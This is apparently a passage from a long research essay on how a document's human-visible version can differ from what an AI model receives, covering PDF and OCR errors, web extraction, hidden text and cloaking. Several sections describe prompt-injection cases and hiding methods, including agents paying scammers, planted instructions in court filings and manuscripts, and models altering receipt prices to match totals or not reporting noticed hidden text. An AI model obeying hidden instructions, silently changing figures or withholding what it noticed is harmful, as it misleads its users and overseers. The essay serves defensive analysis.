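| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The 6.81% amounts to about 320 papers. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these findings at random, and all were harmless. Most came from LaTeX, a typesetting system that many scientists use, which often embeds fonts without a character map. The text extracted from such a paper may still contain errors, even though nobody tampered with it. Because the sample was small, as many as one in ten of the flagged papers could still have a different explanation.

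Based on the web figures, a department that receives 10,000 ordinary PDFs would get at most 98 high-confidence warnings. Staff could check that many by hand, or send only those files for the slower comparison. A publisher that receives 10,000 papers would get nearly 700. Liu and Ming recommend the scanner for this kind of triage and advise against blocking files on its warnings alone. In the assessment published with the paper, the conference reviewers added that the scanner's rules are fixed, so users can't accept more missed gaps to reduce false alarms.

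Two of seven samples from another research toolkit passed the scanner. They contained hidden metadata and zero-width characters, which are outside the 25 gaps, so the checks for invisible characters described in the previous section are still necessary.

### Digits that changed inside the scanner

A scanned receipt has no text to conflict with its picture until OCR adds character codes, but the picture itself may already be wrong. In July 2013, the German researcher David Kriesel reported in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that a Xerox machine had changed the room sizes on a building plan. One figure went from 21.11 to 14.13, according to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*. In a table of costs, a 65 became an 85. OCR was switched off, and the false digits were as sharp as the real ones.

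The cause was a compression method in the JBIG2 image format. The software cuts a page into small patches, groups those that look alike and stores one patch from each group. It then pastes that patch wherever a member of the group appeared. If a small 6 is grouped with 8s, the copy shows a clear 8. A lossless version also stores the difference between each original patch and its substitute, which restores the 6. Kriesel concluded that Xerox had left this correction out.

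Xerox at first described the problem as a known side effect of one setting. In Kriesel's *Conference call with Xerox*, the company's representatives explain that this setting, named "normal", produced small files but reduced accuracy. Xerox assured customers that the factory settings were safe. Within days, Kriesel reproduced the error at the recommended quality and an even finer resolution. Xerox then confirmed a software bug that had existed for eight years and could affect every quality setting. It began to release patches on 22 August 2013, but hundreds of thousands of machines needed them and Xerox had no central list of customers. In March 2015, Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archiving.

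The file differs from the paper, but the manager and the model would both receive 85, so this error is not a divergence as defined earlier. Comparing the page with its text layer or checking a file hash would not reveal it. Kriesel's colleagues noticed it only because a large room had a smaller area than its neighbour and the costs in the table were supposed to rise from row to row. A company that destroys receipts after scanning them loses the only reliable evidence.

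### Recognition errors

OCR software can also misread a correct scan. Researchers usually measure this with the character error rate,

CER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted characters and N is the length of the correct text. The formula gives every character the same weight. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) objects to this with the example of 1,250.00 read as 12,500.00. That takes three edits, so on a page of 3,000 characters it adds only 0.1% to the error rate, although the amount is ten times too high.

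Tests that score individual facts give a better idea of the risk. *FinCriticalED* (2025) checked whether facts in financial documents survived the conversion to text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preserved 97.23% of them, and the traditional OCR system PP-OCRv5 preserved 91.91%. GPT-5 preserved only 66.83% of the numerical facts. Even in the best result, about one fact in 36 was wrong. At that rate, if errors were independent, a claim that depended on five facts would contain at least one error 13% of the time.

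Image quality also affects how accurately models extract content. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models on 1,475 generated pages, in clean copies and in copies that people had photographed, photocopied or sent through social media. On a 100-point scale, scores averaged 11.61 points lower for the second group. The scores combine text, tables and formulas, so the drop can't be converted into a share of misread receipts. Even with a clean image, one model changed a shipping total from $426,370 to $420,370, though it copied the amount in words correctly. When a document gives an amount in both digits and words, software can compare the two.

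### Readers that correct or invent text

Traditional OCR identifies characters mainly by their shape, so its mistakes are often easy to spot ("d1nner"). Vision-language models also use their knowledge of language, which helps them read faint print but can lead them to replace the text on the page with something more plausible. If one model transcribes a receipt and another checks the claim, any invented words become part of the second model's input and make that input unsound in the sense defined earlier. If a single model does both, the invention counts as a model error.

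Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured how often systems correct text they should copy. They altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 documents, for example by scrambling the middle letters of words, and had 15 systems transcribe the pages. The results for five of them on English pages with scrambled words were:

| System | Words misread on a clean page | Scrambled words misread | Errors on scrambled words that restored the usual spelling | Unaltered words misread on the same page |
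|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional OCR) | 0.40% | 0.69% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35% | 0.60% | 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73% | 3.37% | 24% | 2.45% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.40% | 3.95% | 31% | 2.93% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.42% | 4.81% | 59% | 3.76% |

The last column is more worrying because a few misspelled words made some models several times more likely to misread correct words elsewhere on the page. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-4B had similar error rates on clean pages but responded differently to the misspellings, so accuracy on clean pages didn't predict this effect. Gemini's result also shows that a model can read a page without rewriting it. Many of the other models tested were small.

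Lee and colleagues then looked inside Qwen3-VL-4B as it read single highlighted words. The model directed more attention to a scrambled word than to the normal one, so it had detected the change. It restored the usual spelling in 20 of about 400 cases. In 19 of those, the model's internal representation of the scrambled word was among the quarter closest to that of the original. It never restored a word of eight letters or more, or one whose letters the researchers had replaced at random, presumably because such strings no longer resembled a known word.

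An amount such as 84.50 isn't a misspelling of anything, so this mechanism may matter less for numbers. But receipts create another expectation, that the items will add up to the total. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, tested models on 10,656 real receipts and similar documents and found that models, especially Gemini 3 Pro, sometimes changed an item's price or added a nonexistent tax line so that the sum came out right. When a receipt had no invoice number, Gemini often made one up. The error analysis counted 516 inventions by Gemini, against 248 by a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on receipts, but gives no separate figure for altered prices. Software that checks only whether the items match the total would miss changes that make them match.

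Models invent text in a different way when documents are damaged. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, scanned from poor microfilm. Several models filled unreadable areas with plausible words, although they had been instructed to mark such text as illegible. Different models produced different words for the same area, so the words can't have come from the page. Some models added names to lists of people or replaced one person or country with another, often where the print was clear. In an archive used to investigate human rights abuses, a single false name could do serious harm. The study gives examples of these errors but doesn't measure how common they are.

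Average scores can hide such failures. The best model, Qwen 3.6 with reasoning, had a median error rate of 1.72% per page, far below the 5.74% of docTR, the best traditional system. But Qwen failed badly on a few pages, which raised its mean to 11.17%, slightly worse than docTR's 10.23%. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) reports similar breakdowns in printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts, where models, unlike the traditional systems, repeated themselves endlessly or switched to another script.

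Researchers are working on remedies. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduced a test in which models judge how legible each character is on blurred or partly covered documents. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) described a training method intended to reduce unwanted corrections. Deliberate manipulation is a separate problem. In *Counterfeit Answers* (2025), Pintore, Pintor and colleagues showed that barely visible changes to a page could mislead two small, older models that read documents as images.

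Lee and colleagues recommend traditional OCR or a carefully chosen specialist model when the exact wording matters, but their pages were crisp, and traditional OCR reads crisp print almost perfectly. On Gardella and colleagues' microfilm, most of the models made fewer errors than traditional OCR on a typical page. The better choice depends on the condition of the documents.

Gardella and colleagues suggest combining the two because they seem to fail in different places, though this needs more testing. For the expense claim, the company could use both to read the receipt and send it to the manager if the totals differ. Matching totals would make a misreading less likely but would not reveal a digit the scanner had already changed.

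## Web pages and email: the source code and the screen

The manager and the model can start from the same PDF, but they usually request a web page separately. The manager's browser can turn the server's response into a version very different from the one the model receives.

Suppose the manager wants to know whether 84.50 euros is plausible for a dinner for two. The restaurant's website shows a set menu at 38 euros a head, so with drinks the bill looks about right. A model making the same check may receive a version of the page with no price or the wrong price.

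### Four versions of one page

The HTML source is the text the server sends. It contains the page's words, tags that mark headings and links, small programs called scripts, and references to style rules, which set colours, sizes and positions. The browser turns the source into a document tree, also called the DOM, with a branch for each heading, paragraph or image. Scripts then add, change and delete branches, so the finished tree can contain words that are not in the source.

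The browser draws the page from this tree and the style rules, and a screenshot shows the part of the page inside the window. The browser also builds an accessibility tree for screen readers, and phones build one for their apps.

| Words on the restaurant's page | HTML source | Document tree | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set menu price, added by a script | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
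| Last year's Christmas menu, switched off by a style rule | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| White text on a white background | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alt text of a photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A web designer's comment in the code | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Allergy notice at the bottom of a long page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only after scrolling |

### What search tools and browsing agents read

Tools that look things up on the web often download a page's source and convert it to text. Anthropic says its web fetch tool retrieves a page's full text but does not support pages that JavaScript builds in the browser.

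In *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues tested the tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes Grok, between September and November 2026. They put random codes in different parts of their own web pages and asked each company's model to repeat them. All three models repeated the codes placed in ordinary HTML text, but none repeated a code that appeared only after a script ran, so all three would miss the 38-euro price.

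The models also failed to return codes stored as plain text inside script blocks. Many sites use such blocks for JSON-LD, a machine-readable summary that can list prices or opening hours for search engines. About 40% of the popular homepages that Chen and colleagues checked had one. Other limits varied by company. OpenAI's tool downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files and then rejected them as unsupported. xAI's tool used only the first half megabyte of a page, without telling the user.

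Browsing agents, which click and type as well as read, work with a running browser. *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guide for web developers by Kulikowski and More, lists screenshots, HTML and the accessibility tree as their main inputs. Modern agents combine these, taking the layout from the screenshot and a list of buttons and links from the HTML and accessibility tree. The guide warns that an agent's visual analysis may discard very small elements and those under a transparent overlay.

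According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, its browser ChatGPT Atlas used the labels and roles written for screen readers. OpenAI has since retired Atlas and now directs users to its desktop app and a Chrome extension for this kind of work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, a 2026 account of one coding agent, describes how the agent's developers switched from plain downloads to a browser engine because the downloads failed on documentation sites built by scripts.

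### How much a plain download misses

A download can look successful even when the content is missing. Web servers send a status code with each response, and 200 means success. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) requested 7,293 pages in October 2026, both with a plain download and with a browser that ran the scripts. About 60% of the plain downloads returned 200, but 20.9% of those lacked the page's main content. On popular sites, the most common problem was a page with its menu and footer but little or none of the article or product list. Other downloads contained only a bot check or an error message.

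A language model assigned these labels and was somewhat too strict. When a different model reviewed a sample, the estimate for that part of the data fell from 25.5% to 20.0%. A similar correction would lower the overall figure to about 16%.

Where both methods returned the main content, the plain download kept a median of 98.5% of the sentences and figures. But on 17.3% of these pages, it lost more than a tenth of them. For the restaurant, one missing figure would be enough to invalidate the check.

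Such failures can also distort citation checks. Zhang examined web sources that experts had previously judged to support particular claims. When every HTTP 200 response was treated as real content, 21.9% of the sources seemed to have changed, up from 5.8%.

Opening every page in a browser would recover much of the missing text, but a browser took a median of 19.7 seconds per page, compared with 1.6 for a plain download. It also failed on 6.5% of the pages where the plain download had worked. A faster approach is to download each page first and open a browser only if the result looks suspicious. Simple checks, such as text length and whether the site redirected to its homepage, caught 86% of the unusable responses in Zhang's reviewed sample, with a false-alarm rate near 5%.

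### Words that the screen never shows

A text extractor can also include words the manager never sees. It removes the tags and scripts from the HTML source and keeps the words in between. Style rules determine which of those words are visible on the screen, but the extractor doesn't apply these rules, so white text on a white background comes out as ordinary text.

The restaurant may have hidden last year's Christmas menu with a style rule instead of deleting it. If that menu cost 65 euros, the extractor passes on that price but misses the current price of 38 euros, which a script adds to the page. The model then receives only the wrong price, although nobody has tried to deceive it.

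In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), people and a language model answered questions about online shops' privacy policies. Their answers differed in one case because the HTML contained policy text that the displayed page did not show.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested the effect with a mock council page about bin collections. The page listed an annual subscription at £52 and contained six instructions for AI assistants. These included instructions to tell the user that the subscription was free, to run a command, and to email configuration files to an outside address. Saxton ran the test in September 2026 and published it in October.

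Four of the six instructions reached the model as ordinary page text. Style rules hid one of them, another was white text on a white background, and a third was in a one-pixel element. The fourth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants, so the model received only three instructions that a human reviewer would not see on the screen. The extractor dropped the other two instructions, which were in a code comment and an image's alt text.

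Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files and send email. Each time, the AI gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. Saxton checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks, emails or agents.

This was one person's experiment with one page on a home system. If each route counts as an independent trial, zero failures out of three is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. Commands to send files to a stranger are also easier to recognise than false claims like those in Liu and Ming's PDF tests.

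Saxton doesn't rely on the model's judgement either, writing that "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". In his system, only an agent with read-only tools may read web pages. If any other agent does so, a separate program blocks it from writing, sending or executing anything for the rest of that run.

### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot excludes text that the styles hide, but it also leaves out much that a person would find by scrolling or opening parts of the page. If a browser window is 800 pixels high and the page is 6,400, one screenshot covers an eighth of the page, and the agent has to scroll to see the rest. Text inside closed menus, tabs and "read more" sections is missing too, even if it is already in the document tree.

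Some tools capture the full height of the page in one picture. This doesn't open the menus, and the pipeline may have to shrink the picture. Under the limit for current Claude models, a picture 1,280 pixels wide and 6,400 high would shrink to about 515 × 2,576, and 12-pixel-tall letters would shrink to less than 5 pixels.

What the manager sees also depends on scrolling and clicking, so a reference view for a web page has to specify the window size, whether the reviewer scrolls to the end, and which menus to open. Otherwise, it is unclear whether an allergy notice missing from the screenshot is an omission or something that neither the manager nor the agent looked for.

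### Hidden instructions on real web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 web archive for typical prompt-injection phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. These counts are minimums because the search could find only known kinds of wording.

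Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions, and people could not see 87% of them. That figure exaggerates how often the model's input differs from what people see, because more than half of the instructions were in HTTP headers (technical information that accompanies a page) and others were in comments or JSON-LD. Many extractors discard all of these. But a text extractor would typically pass on the 2,703 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in ordinary page elements hidden by styles.

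Only 13 of the instructions were designed to extract secrets. Many told AI systems to produce nonsense, apparently to disrupt automated data collection. Others forbade the reuse of personal data or were designed to expose bots.

To measure the effect, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them, in four formats.

| Format given to the model | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
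|---|---|---|
| Plain text, tags removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| Snapshot from a running browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |

Khodayari and colleagues suggest that plain text did worst because it removes the tags and styling that show an instruction was hidden. Removing the tags would also have deleted some instructions, so the plain-text rate for those that reached the model was probably higher than 3.9%. HTML looks safer partly because some pages were too long for some models to accept. The snapshot had the same rate as HTML, with far fewer failures.

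Some hidden instructions are designed to make money. The security company Zscaler's July 2026 report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two campaigns. In one, a fake documentation page for programmers offered a three-dollar licence key. Human visitors also saw the payment options, but text positioned outside the visible page and a JSON-LD block presented the purchase to AI agents as the routine fix for an error. Ten code repositories linked to similar sites.

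Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, with no spending limit, and ran it with 26 different models in a sandbox. Four paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but these were for larger amounts and may have come from earlier scams. The search tools that Chen and colleagues tested would have dropped the JSON-LD but probably kept the off-page text.

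The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to declare the fake site authoritative. No model accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the real one. Without that reference, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another.

### Email

Most formatted emails are also HTML, so an assistant that extracts the text can pick up words that the mail program never displays. Legitimate newsletters hide text too, such as a short summary that appears in the inbox list but not in the opened message. Emails often include a separate plain-text version, which doesn't have to match the HTML one. A shop might update the price in only one version, so the customer and the assistant get different prices.

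*Threat Spotlight* (2025), from the email security company Barracuda, reported attacks that hid prompts for AI assistants inside harmless-looking emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Barracuda described a campaign in October 2026 aimed at both the recipient and the assistant. The sample email looked like internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment that led to malware or stolen login details. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text could make the assistant present it as urgent in its inbox summary.

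Barracuda listed four common hiding methods: HTML comments, text made invisible by styles, zero-width characters, and Base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits. It advised companies to strip hidden elements before an assistant reads the message. Barracuda gave no figure for the size of the campaign, so its report shows that such emails exist but not how often an ordinary inbox receives one.

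### A different page for AI visitors

In all the cases so far, the hidden words are somewhere in the page, and a reviewer could find them by reading the source. This doesn't work if the server sends AI systems a different page, a practice called cloaking. Some sites do the same to search engines, which have fought the practice for years. *A Whole New World* (2025) explains that a server can recognise its visitors by the name their software gives in each request (the user agent), by their network address, or by whether they run scripts.

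In October 2025 the security company SPLX showed that the same method works against AI products. SPLX's test sites checked the user agent and served different content to ChatGPT and Perplexity (The Hacker News, 2025). These were controlled experiments, so they don't measure how many real sites do this.

Inspecting the page in a browser can't reveal the difference, because the browser sends its own request and the server responds with the page meant for people. The source code, document tree and any hidden text the manager examines all come from that response. Changing the browser's user agent to imitate an AI tool would expose only the simplest kind of cloaking, because the manager's network address would still show that the request didn't come from the tool.

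AI tools that identify themselves honestly are easier to target with cloaking. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the tools of OpenAI and Anthropic gave their own names and connected from only one or two cloud networks, so a server could single them out with one rule. xAI's tool presented itself as an ordinary browser and used addresses on more than a thousand networks, which makes it harder to target but also harder for a site to refuse or limit. An agent inside the user's own browser, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, avoids part of the problem because it can work on the page the user has open.

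Many differences between the two responses are harmless or even helpful. Zhang found that 107 of the 10,000 most popular sites supplied Markdown, a simple text format, when a program asked for it. But such a version is not guaranteed to match the page. Conductor, a marketing software company, reports that companies selling advice on visibility in AI answers now recommend separate content for bots, a practice Conductor advises against. Bot checks are another common cause of differences. Among Zhang's cited sources, 8.2% of the apparently successful downloads contained only a challenge or a refusal, and four document and scholarly sites accounted for two thirds of these.

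The model may also receive an old copy of a page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI stored pages and reused them for other customers. After a page changed, OpenAI's answers could reflect the old version for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic's and xAI's answers could do so for a day or more. On 90 frequently updated homepages, 65% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than an hour old and 7% from copies more than a week old. If the restaurant raised its price this morning, the manager could see the new price while the model still reports the old one.

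Nobody has measured how often websites use cloaking against AI systems. Khodayari and colleagues note that Common Crawl would miss it, since a site can send an ordinary page to the archive's crawler and an altered one to particular AI agents. Comparing a plain download with a browser's version, as Zhang did, would also miss it if the server recognises neither as an AI product. To find out what a model received, an investigator needs the response the model's own software downloaded. Anthropic's API gives developers the retrieved text and the time of retrieval, but in Chen and colleagues' tests the other companies' tools returned no retrieval time.

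## What human review certifies when the two versions differ

The manager has read the expense claim and approved it, and the company treats that approval as a reason to let the model act on the file. But the model may have received a different version. How much the approval is then worth depends on a short argument:

1. The reviewer inspects the human view.
2. Approval is evidence only about what the reviewer inspected.
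3. The model acts on the model input.
4. Approval therefore supports the model's action only as far as the human view and the model input agree.

"Agree" here means that there is no divergence between the two. Each premise is broadly right but needs some qualification.

### What a reviewer inspects

An ordinary document viewer sometimes gives a clue that a file contains text it doesn't display. In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company in Connecticut without a lawyer, filed a motion with tiny white type on a white background. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the hidden text instructed any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it. Masnick (2026) reports in *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* that the text also instructed the model to work towards undoing a clerk's ruling.

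Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, write that Judge Walter Spader was reading on paper when he noticed that two of Elliott's filings had more white space than the others. A closer look revealed hidden instructions. Elliott claimed to be auditing the court's AI systems, but hid messages in later filings, two of them on the morning of the hearing, and called those a joke. On 6 August Spader barred Elliott from filing electronically. Bush and Gray believe this is the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

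The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had no effect on any ruling. Spader found it by looking beyond the normal display, which premise 1 doesn't allow for. However, he had reason to look only because the hidden lines took up space on the page, and many of the PDF gaps described earlier leave no visible trace. A manager could routinely check the text layer of every file, but would then be reviewing something much closer to the model input.

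### What approval is evidence of

Suppose two expense claims look identical in a viewer, but one contains a hidden line about the finance director's approval. The manager has no basis for treating them differently. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds of a hidden line after approval = odds before × P(approval | hidden line) / P(approval | no hidden line)

For files that look alike, the two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1 and approval leaves the odds unchanged. If one in 1,000 claims that look like this has a hidden line, then one in 1,000 of those the manager approves also has one. This is true whether the manager spends ten seconds or an hour on each claim.

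Trust in the sender can make up for some of this. Spader's decision, which Berman (2026) quotes in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, describes court filings as depending on readers' trust that what they see is what the filer wrote. The duty of candour and the threat of sanctions give filers a reason to live up to that trust. A company may likewise trust an employee whose claims have been accurate for years, but that trust comes from the employee's record and would be just as strong if the manager had never opened the file. Trust also doesn't protect against accidents, such as a line left over from an earlier draft.

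### What the model acts on

Premise 3 follows almost directly from the definition of model input. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions in PDFs, points out that the text a program extracts from a file may matter more for security than the version the user sees, because the extracted text determines what enters the prompt. An agent can reopen the file and inspect its parts, as Claude Code did in Li's tests, but this only adds to its input.

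Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a small experiment with an algebra quiz. Two PDFs showed the same five problems, an example marked as ungraded, and an optional challenge. The second PDF had extra material in its text layer. Howard gave each file to Claude and to OpenAI's Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete answer sheet.

| Change in the second PDF's text layer | Response of both assistants |
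|---|---|
| A sixth algebra problem | Solved it |
| A request to name the model's provider and version | Gave no visible answer |
| A request involving a cryptographic signature | Did not comply |
| An instruction borrowed from *The Shining* | Did not reproduce the phrase |
| Two visible questions in reverse order | Answered in the printed order |

Neither assistant added a sixth problem when it received the ordinary quiz, but both solved one when they received the second PDF. Claude noted that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page and said it had included the problem for completeness. Codex solved it despite writing that it was treating notes addressed to AI as document content and not as instructions.

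The equation, t² − 11t + 24 = 0, is harmless, and both assistants found the correct solutions, 3 and 8. But a teacher who approved the printed quiz would have approved only five of the six problems the assistants received. The assistants didn't follow the additions that looked like commands, but they solved the one that looked like part of the quiz. Howard ran each combination only once, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

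### How much an approval is worth

The argument's conclusion can be expressed in numbers. Let s be the share of approved files whose human view really is acceptable, and d the share of approved files with a divergence. Then

share of approved files with an acceptable model input ≥ s − d

If the manager's approvals are right 98% of the time and the two versions differ in one approved file in 1,000, the model input is acceptable for at least 97.9% of approved files. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the manager's own mistakes, so for routine files from honest senders, approval is nearly as reliable for the model input as for the version the manager saw.

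This calculation fails if the sender wants to mislead the model, because d then depends on what the sender chooses to do, and past files are a poor guide to that. A company could process thousands of ordinary claims without trouble and still have no protection against the first dishonest one.

### Checking material before a model uses it

Lawyers face this problem whenever they give an AI tool a document from the other side. Spader warned that witness statements, expert reports and documents produced by an opponent could carry hidden instructions. If a lawyer reads such a document on screen, finds it harmless and gives it to the tool, the approval covers only the visible page. The model has not yet produced an answer that might reveal a problem.

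Bush and Gray say patent lawyers have a particular reason to be careful. US applicants must submit the main text of an application as a Word file or pay a surcharge, and patent examiners use AI tools to search it. Outsiders can also add documents to an applicant's file, and a competitor would benefit if hidden text led a tool to narrow the patent's scope.

Bush and Gray advise lawyers to compare the displayed page with the extracted text, for example by selecting everything and pasting it as plain text. This is a useful check for hidden text and would reveal white type like Elliott's. But the pasted text comes from the lawyer's own PDF program, and Liu and Ming found that programs can extract different text from the same file, so it may differ from the model's input.

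### Checking an answer against its source

A reviewer who compares a model's answer with the source can often spot an addition, because the answer contains something the page does not. But the reviewer may misjudge where the extra material came from. A teacher with the printed quiz could easily dismiss the sixth solution as a hallucination, even though the model had read its input correctly. Claude's note would have prevented that mistake, but models don't always include one.

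Omissions are harder to catch. If the extracted text lacks the "already reimbursed" stamp, a model can write a summary in which every statement matches the page. To notice that the summary leaves out the stamp, the reviewer has to read the source separately.

Judgements and ratings are harder still to check, as hidden prompts in scientific papers show. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in manuscripts to get favourable reviews from AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv. Lin calls this a lower bound, because the searches covered only particular phrases and authors could remove a prompt before making a paper public.

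In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested five of the prompts that authors had used and found no measurable effect on GPT-4o's ratings. They then wrote their own prompts and added them to papers that a leading AI conference had rejected.

| Model | Papers | Average rating without hidden text (out of 10) | Average rating with the more effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
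| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.93 | 9.79 |
| o3 | 2 | 6.40 | 9.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.23 | 8.19 |

A referee can check whether a paper contains a particular experiment but can't disprove a rating of 9.79 from the text, so the inflated score looks like an ordinary opinion. The tests date from 2025, and newer models may respond differently. GPT-4o's ratings should be treated with caution even without hidden text, since it gave ratings of nearly eight out of ten to papers that human referees had rejected.

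### Curating training data

Developers train large language models on collections too big for people to read, and Collu and colleagues say that fully cleaning them is impossible. Companies can review samples, especially from the smaller collections they use to adapt a model to a task. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen documents and find no problems, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the documents in the collection have a problem they would recognise. But if they review displayed pages while the model trains on extracted text, they learn nothing from the sample about problems that appear only in the text.

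Labels can also depend on details missing from the model's input. Suppose a person reads the tax number on a full-size receipt and correctly enters it as the label. If the pipeline then shrinks the image until the number is illegible, training rewards the model for producing a number it can't read, which may teach it to guess.

Developers run their own training pipelines, so they can show reviewers the processed text and images. Someone could still change the data after the review.

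### Reconstructing an incident from logs

Suppose a PDF shows a dinner total of 84.50 on both the expense claim and the receipt, but the extraction software passes one of them to the model as 34.50. The model rejects the claim because the totals don't match. An investigator who opens the stored PDF sees 84.50 in both places and concludes that the model misread it. The log contains the PDF but not the extracted text, which would show that the error happened before the model received the input.

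Processing the file again may not reproduce what the model received, because providers change their software. OpenAI, for example, has changed the size at which GPT-5.2 receives images. A website may have changed its page since the model read it, and a log that stores text instead of tokens loses some detail. Outsiders have even less information. Howard, for example, could not control how either assistant processed the quiz, and the answer sheets didn't record the processing steps.

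A useful log contains the extracted text, the resized images and the assembled prompt as well as the original file. Such a log takes more storage and may hold more personal data, so companies have a reason to keep less.

### Legal duties on logging and oversight

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including tools that screen job applications and tools that help judges research facts and law. A program that checks expense claims probably isn't in that category.

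Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or major changes and to monitor the system in use. For most high-risk systems, the article doesn't specifically require a record of the input, either as supplied or as processed.

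The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must include the input data that led to a match, along with the time of use, the database and the people who verified the result. The Act defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by an AI system" on which the system bases its output. The ingestion pipeline would normally be part of the system, so the original camera image probably meets this definition. A regulator could argue that the system based its output on the resized image, but the wording doesn't clearly require anyone to keep the resized version.

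Article 14, on human oversight, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. For remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

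Article 14 does not explicitly give overseers access to the model input. A provider could probably comply by supplying the original file and explaining the system's limits, although overseers arguably need the model input to interpret an output correctly. The two people who confirm a match may both examine the full-size image, in which case neither could tell what resizing had removed from the model's input.

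Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to this amendment, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the examples above. They will apply from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) to AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by Annex I.

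BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes that organisations using a high-risk system will have to keep its logs for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* goes further than Article 12 and suggests recording input and output data. A company that follows this advice still has to decide which version of the input to store.

Connecticut's court rules have a similar gap. They require people who use AI for a filing to verify its output. Spader noted that this duty doesn't cover someone who manipulates the input to another person's tool, so he relied on the duty of candour and the court's general authority over its own proceedings.

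### Can models catch hidden text themselves?

A critic could object that reviewers needn't worry about hidden text because models often detect it. There is some evidence that they do. In May 2026 Galileu, an AI tool used by Brazil's labour courts, detected hidden instructions in a petition. The court's statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026), says that the tool blocked the text and alerted the judge, who checked it before acting. Bush and Gray report that the court fined two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim. In July, Galileu detected another hidden prompt in Bahia, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

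It is unclear how much the model itself contributed to detecting the attack. A court technology official said that detecting such attacks takes specialised techniques, which suggests that Galileu relies on more than the model alone. A general chatbot may not have the same protection.

Even if a model notices hidden text, it may not tell the user. 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and didn't mention the hidden text until it was asked about prompt injection, when it said it had noticed the text and ignored it. That answer is weak evidence of what happened during the first response, because the question could have prompted ChatGPT to look. In Howard's experiment, both assistants reported the sixth problem, but only after doing the extra work. A report like that would come too late if an agent had already sent a payment or an email.

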